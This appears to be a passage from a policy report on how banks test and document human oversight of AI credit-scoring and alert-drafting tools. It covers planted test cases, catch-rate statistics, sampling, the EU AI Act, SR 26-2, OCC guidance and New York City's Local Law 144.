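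If senior officers re-examine all 30 overrides from each reviewer, they should uphold 20 of A's and only five of B's. This takes about a day of work per reviewer and quickly reveals B's poor overrides, but it cannot find the errors each reviewer accepted. Both accepted 970 results, of which 30 were wrong for A and 45 for B. A random sample of 100 accepted results from each reviewer would contain about three errors for A and about five for B, a difference that could easily be chance. Measuring the catch rate this way would take many hundreds of second reviews, and the senior officers would miss some errors themselves.

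### Planted cases

The bank can avoid this problem by moving the planted errors from the training test into the officers' ordinary queue. The Dutch authority calls the technique mystery shopping, after the fake customers who test shops, and the ICO's toolkit lists it as an option. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

Suppose an officer catches 20 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 40%, but another 50 cases would probably give a somewhat different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

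[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Adding cases narrows the interval slowly.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
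| 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

Ten cases provide very little information about an officer. Fifty are enough to distinguish officer A from officer B. If B made five catches in 50 cases, the interval would be 4% to 21%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

If one case in 20 is planted, an officer who reviews 30 cases a day will see 50 planted cases in about seven weeks and spend 5% of that time on fictitious applicants. At one in 100, reaching 50 takes about eight months. If Tool A is already wrong in 5% of cases, the higher rate also doubles the number of errors the officer sees. People may catch more errors when they see them often, so the result may overstate how well the officer would do without planted cases. If the bank runs the tests permanently, that extra alertness is a benefit.

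The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling and does not correct for planted errors that are easier to catch than real ones. An obvious error, such as an income entered as €290,000 a month, would inflate every reviewer's catch rate. The bank should base its planted cases on mistakes found through complaints, second reviews or the vendor's tests, and report the catch rate separately for each type of mistake. It also needs sound cases, as in training, but here to estimate the rate of wrong overrides.

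The Dutch authority's recurring mystery shopping suggests testing officers during ordinary work, but AESIA's advice on forced errors rules that out. Tests in the live queue are more realistic because officers don't know when they are being watched, but a planted case must never have real effects. For Tool A, the software has to block the letter and any query to a credit bureau. For Tool B, it has to stop an escalated test alert from becoming a report to the authorities about a person who did nothing wrong. If the bank cannot guarantee those blocks, it should test outside the live queue, even though that is less realistic.

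### Testing staff without frightening them

Planted cases briefly deceive employees. The bank can reduce the deception by telling officers in advance that it runs these tests, roughly how often, and how it uses the results, and by revealing each test soon after the officer decides. Revealing the tests also gives officers feedback that their ordinary work seldom provides.

The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm. It says an organisation should not punish a reviewer for a mistake made in going against the algorithm, but that incorrect decisions may still have consequences and the organisation must be able to assess the quality of reviews. These positions are compatible if a poor result leads to more training or a temporary loss of authority to decide alone.

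Another reason to keep test results out of bonuses is that officers' scores can differ widely by chance. Suppose all 14 of the bank's officers have a true catch rate of 40% and each faces 50 planted errors. The best and worst officers will typically finish about 12 catches apart, for example with 26 (52%) and 14 (28%). A manager who ranked officers by these scores would reward and blame them for luck.

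Like the test results, the review record is personal data, and describes someone's working day in detail. To show that an officer examined a case, the bank needs the times, the documents opened and the reason, but not keystrokes or webcam pictures. Line managers can work with team figures, while a small quality team holds the individual results. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' performance, and officers are more likely to trust a scheme that their representatives helped to design. If the bank bought an AI system to evaluate officers from these records, that system could itself be high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring workers' performance.

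A bank can still use individual results to protect applicants. The ICO's toolkit calls for a process to re-review or overturn decisions, for instance after one rogue reviewer is discovered. If tests show that an officer performs like reviewer B, the bank should re-review that officer's past decisions, starting with the overrides, because 25 of reviewer B's 30 overrides were wrong.

### How many cases one person can review

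The Dutch authority does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on each case, because that depends on the decision. It suggests working out a suitable time by going through the process several times with the people who do the work, using synthetic data if necessary. It also cites research on content moderators at a large social network who had only a few seconds for each post. The researcher concluded that such jobs exist partly to give the impression of human agency where there is very little.

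The sum for Tool A is simple:

cases per day = minutes available for review / average minutes per case

Suppose trials show that 70% of applications take eight minutes and the other 30%, in which the officer must work through the credit file, take 20. The average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 = 11.6 minutes. A 7.5-hour working day has 450 minutes, but breaks, meetings and colleagues' questions might take 100 of them. The remaining 350 minutes are enough for 30 cases, which is the limit in the bank's impact assessment.

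That limit is right only for that mix of cases. If the bank starts to attract younger applicants and half of the applications need a full look at the credit file, the average rises to 14 minutes and the limit should fall to 25. An officer held to 30 would have to cut 70 minutes of review time, most likely from the credit file. Recorded review times can reveal this before a wrong letter does. If the share of flagged applications rises while the average review time stays flat, officers are probably skipping checks.

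### When a sample can replace case-by-case review

Fourteen officers at 30 cases each can examine 420 applications a day. If 1,000 arrive, the bank might review 420 and leave the other 580 to the automated system. Under the ICO's interpretation, those 580 would be solely automated decisions, however carefully the officers reviewed the rest. In the EU, the bank would need one of the GDPR's exceptions for them, such as necessity for a contract, and would have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked. Without an exception, it would need 34 officers to review all 1,000, or would have to take fewer applications.

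Sampling is easier to justify where the automated step has no significant effect on anyone. Closing one of Tool B's alerts usually changes nothing for the customer, whereas the ICO gives an automated account freeze over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. The bank could therefore let analysts check a sample of proposed closures, as far as anti-money-laundering law permits, and have a person examine every case in which it might restrict an account.

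In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error rate, and suggests returning to manual review when results fall below the accepted level. At least part of the sample has to be random, because analysts who check only the alerts that look risky will miss the ones that Tool B wrongly makes look safe.

Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that there are none. If Tool B wrongly closed 1% of alerts, a random sample of 300 would contain no wrong closure about 5% of the time:

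0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If analysts check a sample of 300 closures and find no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With 2,000 closures a day, that still allows up to 20 wrong ones. This holds only if analysts recognise every wrong closure they see. If planted cases have shown that they catch only 40%, finding no errors in the sample rules out only error rates above about 2.5%, or 50 wrong closures a day.

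## How auditors and supervisors use the records to judge compliance

A bank that knows how often its officers catch errors may still have to demonstrate this to supervisors, auditors and courts, who usually review a decision months later and rely mainly on the file. The AI Act prescribes much of what that file must contain and lets the vendor assess it first, while US bank supervisors prescribe very little and ask questions afterwards.

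### The vendor assesses itself

Article 43 of the AI Act lets vendors assess their own credit-scoring tools, and most other systems in Annex III, through a procedure called internal control. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which need an independent assessor. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then checks the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that the tool's design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

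A quality management system is a company's set of written policies and procedures for making its products reliably. Article 17 lists thirteen subjects it must cover, including testing, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Tool A's vendor, for example, might require a tester to repeat the stability check for applicants with short credit histories before it releases a refitted model. A supervisor can ask for the written procedure and the signed result from each release. If the vendor has released five refitted models and can produce only three results, it has not followed its own procedure.

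Good records can also spare the vendor a repeat assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the vendor planned and covered in the first assessment does not count as substantial. If the vendor documented its yearly refit of Tool A in advance, with limits on how much the model may change, it can refit the tool without a new assessment. Without that documentation, it may have to repeat the whole procedure.

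The authority that enforces the Act can overrule a vendor's assessment of its own compliance. For AI systems connected with financial services, that authority is normally the country's financial supervisor. If the supervisor makes a reasoned request, the vendor must hand over its documentation and the logs under its control. The supervisor can also demand the source code if other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. A company that answers an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as an invented test result, risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, even if nothing is wrong with the tool itself.

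### What the European standards will settle

Harmonised standards should reduce providers' guesswork about what a supervisor will accept. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply. An authority can still find that the provider falls short, but it then has to justify that finding.

The standard on quality management, prEN 18286, is furthest along. CEN and CENELEC released the draft for public comment in October 2025, and a year later it was the one standard the European Parliament's researchers counted as finished. A vendor can already base its Article 17 procedures on it, but the presumption of conformity depends on publication in the Official Journal.

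The most important draft for overseers is prEN 18229-1, because it covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. If its publication slips more than six months past the planned date of May 2027, vendors of credit-scoring systems will have to interpret those articles themselves when the rules start to apply.

Both standards are for providers. The Commission did not ask for a harmonised standard on Article 26(2), under which the bank must choose competent overseers and support them. A vendor could earn the presumption for the "Hold reasons" control even if no officer at the bank has ever used it. A supervisor has to rely on the bank's training records, review records and test results to find out whether the officers can oversee Tool A, and there is no official benchmark for any of them.

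### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor may offer the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a substitute for all this. The certificate covers the vendor's organisation. An independent certification body reads the vendor's policies, interviews staff and samples records to confirm that the vendor has a working system for managing its AI activities. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

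The vendor chooses which parts of its business the audit covers. It also selects controls from an annex to the standard, which includes controls on event logs and on information for users. It gives its reasons for leaving any out in a statement of applicability. The bank should therefore ask for that statement and for the scope of the certificate, since a certificate for the vendor's fraud-detection division would not cover Tool A.

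An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act, even if it has the right scope. The Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, and an auditor can certify a management system without testing whether Tool A's reasons are faithful. The standard also lets an organisation manage risks according to its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A vendor could reasonably accept occasional wrong reasons in refusal letters as a commercial risk, even though the applicants who receive them might find them unacceptable. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality management standard for that Act.

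The certificate still has some value because a certified vendor probably has document control, named owners and a routine for fixing faults. The vendor should therefore be able to find its test results when the bank asks for them, and the bank should then read them.

### US banks: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC devoted a section of their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, to documentation. They told banks to write enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and main assumptions. Because people who know a model well may see little point in describing it, the agencies advised banks to give them incentives to do so.

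The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, has a documentation passage of two sentences and 44 words.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | People unfamiliar with the model | Not specified |
| Writers | Developers, validators, people who monitor the model, and managers who chose it | Not specified |
| Purpose | Continuity, tracking of recommendations and exceptions, and visible compliance with policy | Continuity, tracking of recommendations and exceptions, and repair of faulty models |
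| Vendor's part | Supply test results and state where the product may not work | Not specified; the bank should try to understand the model |
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences | Potential for adverse *financial* consequences |

The first row is the biggest loss for anyone who has to check Tool A later. It in effect tested whether a competent stranger could work out from the file what the tool does. The last row matters for applicants because a wrong reason in a refusal letter harms the applicant, but under the new definition it is a model risk only if it could also cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

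The new guidance also discusses documentation as part of validation, the process of checking that a model performs as expected. Validators document the model's design, including the main choices, assumptions and data. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. An explanation tool's output can therefore become evidence about the model it explains. If a validator uses Tool A's attributions to conclude that the scoring model is sound, and those attributions are unfaithful, the signed validation report will repeat the error. A validator should use a second method, or first test the attributions against the model.

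Supervisors also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary. An OCC examiner reviewing Tool A now has general principles and the newer framework for AI to work from, but not the 1997 guidance.

#### Effective challenge

Both versions rely on what the agencies call effective challenge, in which objective experts critically analyse a model and get it changed where necessary. The Federal Reserve says they need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

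Effective challenge requires someone to question the model and its explanations as a whole. Credit officers do not provide it because they question one output at a time. At the bank, the challenger might be a model specialist who discovers that Tool A's top reason is unstable for applicants with short histories. She has the expertise, but she lacks independence if her bonus depends on launching Tool A by June, and she lacks standing if the lending department can ignore her memo. An examiner can check the records for a finding, a reply from the people responsible for the model, and a dated change, in that order. Ten validation reports without a single finding that led to a change should worry an examiner more than one report with three serious findings.

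Under the guidance, internal auditors should judge whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but should generally not repeat the validation. An auditor at the bank would check that somebody had recomputed the attributions, not redo the work.

The new text is less strict about when validation happens and how the bank organises it. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model sooner if it gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people concerned about them, and considers limits on use. For Tool A, those people include the credit officers. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. That is reasonable, but examiners need more time to judge rigour, which requires a careful reading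 of the file, than to check an organisation chart.

#### Vendor models and generative AI

The agencies accept that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still expect the principles to apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether the model stays accurate. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the SR 26-2 letter, adds that a bank should document and justify any adjustments made to fit a vendor model to its business. For instance, if the bank asked the vendor to replace "all applicants" with "approved applicants" as Tool A's reference data, the file should contain the reason.

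SR 11-7 had put more of the burden on vendors, so banks could argue in negotiations that the supervisor expected the vendor's test results. That argument is weaker now, though it may become stronger again. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), the agency's list of its notices, includes proposed guidance on third-party risk dated 11 September 2026.

The agencies excluded generative AI, and therefore Tool B, from SR 26-2 because they considered it novel and fast-changing. A footnote states that a bank's own risk management practices should guide the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The bank therefore has to decide what to record about Tool B, and an examiner can ask how it decided.

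#### What "no supervisory criticism" means

The agencies say they will not criticise banks for departing from SR 26-2, but "criticise" has a narrow meaning here. Under the OCC's underlying rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, examiners criticise a bank by issuing "matters requiring attention", formal notices of a problem that the bank must fix. The rule also treats any numerical thresholds in guidance as examples only. Even if the OCC published a minimum share of errors that bank officers should catch, an OCC examiner could not cite a bank merely for falling below it.

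Under an exception in a footnote to the statement, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. If Tool A gives refused applicants the wrong reasons, the bank violates Regulation B. An examiner can act on that violation without mentioning the missing documentation that allowed it to continue for a year.

This gives banks an incentive not to test the reasons they give applicants. A bank that records a bad test result creates evidence against itself, and it could have skipped the test without violating the guidance. Without testing, however, a bank cannot find its mistakes before an applicant's lawyer does.

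### What examiners may ask about AI

In a May 2026 blog post, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin took the OCC's half-yearly risk report as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming. The OCC issued its examiner framework in November. The framework sets no expectations for banks, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks can still read it to see what examiners may ask about.

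The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six headings. The "assurance" heading includes documentation, internal audit, testing and vendor risk, which are all meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. On that reading, a policy requiring analysts to check Tool B's drafts would not be enough without evidence that they still do so, such as edited drafts or results from planted cases.

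The framework distinguishes two forms of human control, much as Spain's AESIA does. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a person "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily someone can reverse the result, and the volume of work. The analyst who signs Tool B's drafts is in the loop. If the bank let Tool B close alerts and gave one analyst a dashboard of 2,000 closures a day, the analyst would nominally be on the loop but could hardly intervene.

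The OCC also lets banks consider the degree of human oversight when they classify the risk of an AI use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, human involvement cannot lower a system's classification. The US approach rewards banks for adding reviewers, which makes sense if the reviewers catch errors, but the experiments give reason to doubt that they do. A bank that puts Tool B in a lower tier because an analyst reads every draft ought to show an examiner that analysts notice bad drafts.

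One of the OCC's examples could lead to the same mistake. It suggests that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. Tool B's risk depends on what happens to its drafts, so it isn't low-risk just because it only drafts. An analyst who accepts a wrong draft closes an alert about possible money laundering.

Lawyers have begun to turn the framework into preparation lists. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli advises banks to document what their AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data they can access and who can shut them down. An opinion article in American Banker proposes a harder test, which is whether the bank can name the person accountable for each AI agent's continuing performance without first making a phone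 call. The analysts' signatures for Tool B do not meet this test, because they show who closed each alert and nobody has signed as accountable for the tool itself.

State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), though many of the largest banks have national charters. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Tool A's vendor probably sells to state-chartered banks too, and will save effort by preparing one set of answers for all of them.

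### One request, followed through the file

Suppose that in June 2028 a financial supervisor in Germany selects application 20417, from the woman with five months of credit history whom the bank refused on 10 January. The supervisor asks the bank to show that the reasons in her letter were right and that a person had considered them. Version 4.2 of Tool A was on the market before December 2027, so the vendor could have argued that the high-risk rules do not apply to it, but in this example the vendor chose to comply anyway. The findings below are invented.

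The supervisor first reads the instructions for use to learn what the officer should have done. Two warnings apply to this applicant. If the credit history is shorter than six months, the officer must check the top reason against the credit file. If two reasons are within 2 points of each other, nobody should rely on their order.

The contributions in the log entry add up to the estimate of 31%, and the entry records that the first warning appeared on the screen. Short credit history contributes +10, only one point more than high card balances.

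The training record shows that Officer 114 passed all five tests on version 4.2, with the same reference data, ten months before the refusal. The officer may decide alone on loans of up to €25,000, and this one was for €9,000. According to the review record, Officer 114 opened the credit file at 10:44, noted that the oldest account dated from August 2027, compared the card balances with the latest statements, and refused the loan at 10:56. The officer decided 27 applications that day, within the limit of 30 in the bank's impact assessment.

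The oversight looks sound until the supervisor reads the letter, which breaks the second warning by giving "short credit history" as the main reason. The officer could not have prevented this, because the letter software ranks the reasons by size and cannot present two as equal. The officer also had no grounds to use "Hold reasons", because the instructions reserve it for a conflict with the application or a sum that does not work, and neither occurred.

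The supervisor also obtains the technical documentation, which the bank has never seen. It contains the test behind the vendor's statement that the top reason changed in 18 of 100 repeat calculations. The vendor ran that test with 10,000 samples per applicant. The log entry shows that Tool A used 2,000 in live operation. Random error in this kind of estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the error in live use is larger by a factor of:

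√(10,000 / 2,000) = √5 ≈ 2.2

The real rate of changed reasons is therefore probably higher than 18 in 100, which would mean the instructions understate a weakness that officers rely on them to learn about. An auditor can see this only by reading the two documents together, and only because the log records the number of samples, a field that Article 12 does not list.

Finally, the supervisor asks how many other letters have the same flaw. The bank searches the log and finds that the top two reasons were within 2 points of each other in 540 of its 3,100 refusals. Because the flaw extends beyond one case, the remedy is a new letter template and a new test by the vendor.

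Officer 114 did nothing wrong. Ben Green worried that oversight rules shift blame to front-line workers, and that could easily have happened here with a less detailed record. If the review record had contained only the word "Refused", the bank might have sent the officer on another training course and kept the template.

An OCC examiner reviewing a US refusal would probably start with the adverse action notice and check whether its reasons match the factors that Tool A scored. The log would matter just as much. But if the bank had automated the decision, as US rules allow, the examiner would have only the model, the log and the notice to compare.

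### Where records were missing

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used an AI model to help decide whom to lend to. Her office alleged that one input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent inaccurate refusal notices. Earnest denied the allegations.

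The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discriminatory effects. Because the missing tests became part of the case, companies have less reason to skip testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. She further alleged that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff. A lender that never asks its underwriters for reasons cannot separate their sound judgements from their whims, and a model trained on their decisions will learn both. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to put the governance of its models in writing, run fair-lending tests and report regularly to the attorney general.

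This was a settlement, so no court examined the evidence. The settlement shows what a state enforcer would treat as a failing, even in the year the federal CFPB was withdrawing its guidance on AI and refusal notices.

New York City tried to make records public. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

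impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination law. The bias audit required by the law also doesn't cover the tool's explanations or the recruiters who read them.

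For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot check whether that belief is correct. Records of human review would be most informative from these employers, but the law does not require any.

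Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors, for a study published the same year. They concluded that the law left basic questions unclear, such as which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so vendors and employers answered them in ways that did little to protect applicants.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received only two. Few complaints are to be expected, since candidates seldom know what software was used to reject them.

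### Paper compliance

Critics expect rules like these to lead to "paper compliance", where an organisation produces the documents an inspector wants and changes nothing else. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's system of controls because the work itself is harder to inspect, and that organisations then arrange themselves to be easy to audit. Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in US employment law in *Working Law* (2016). Employers responded to civil rights legislation with policies and grievance procedures, and judges gradually accepted these as signs of compliance without asking whether they worked.

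The same could happen at the bank. It could buy a certified tool, run a webinar, file the attendance list and have every officer tick "I have considered all relevant information". Each document would be genuine. Writing them would also take time away from reviewing. Burdens like these may have been a reason SR 26-2 cut the documentation passage to two sentences, since it cites industry feedback as one reason for the revision.

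The OCC, itself a supervisor, used AI to help prepare its framework and discloses in a footnote that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". A reader cannot tell from this who the person was, what they checked or whether they changed anything. If a bank offered the same sentence about Tool B's drafts, an examiner should ask for those details.

Outsiders still need the records because they have little other evidence. An examiner can sit beside Officer 114 for a morning, but people are more careful when someone is watching, and the examiner will learn nothing about a refusal in January. Running test cases through Tool A is better, provided that somebody recorded which version and reference data were in use. For a past decision, the alternative to a record is usually the bank's word. In New York, such assurances are of little use to an outsider, who cannot even tell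 which employers the law covers.

The critics are right about records that look the same whether or not the oversight works, such as attendance lists and ticked boxes. Results from planted errors can show that oversight is failing, and so can a log that someone compares with the vendor's tests, so an examiner with limited time should ask for those first.

The bank can still game catch rates, and managers who know that examiners look at them may be tempted to plant errors that nobody could miss. The examiner can respond by inspecting the planted cases or supplying some. The examiner should also choose which refusals to read. If the examiner selects 30 at random, the sample will include at least one hollow review record about 96% of the time if one record in ten is hollow, but only about 45% of the time if one in 50 is. These figures don't apply if the bank picks the cases.
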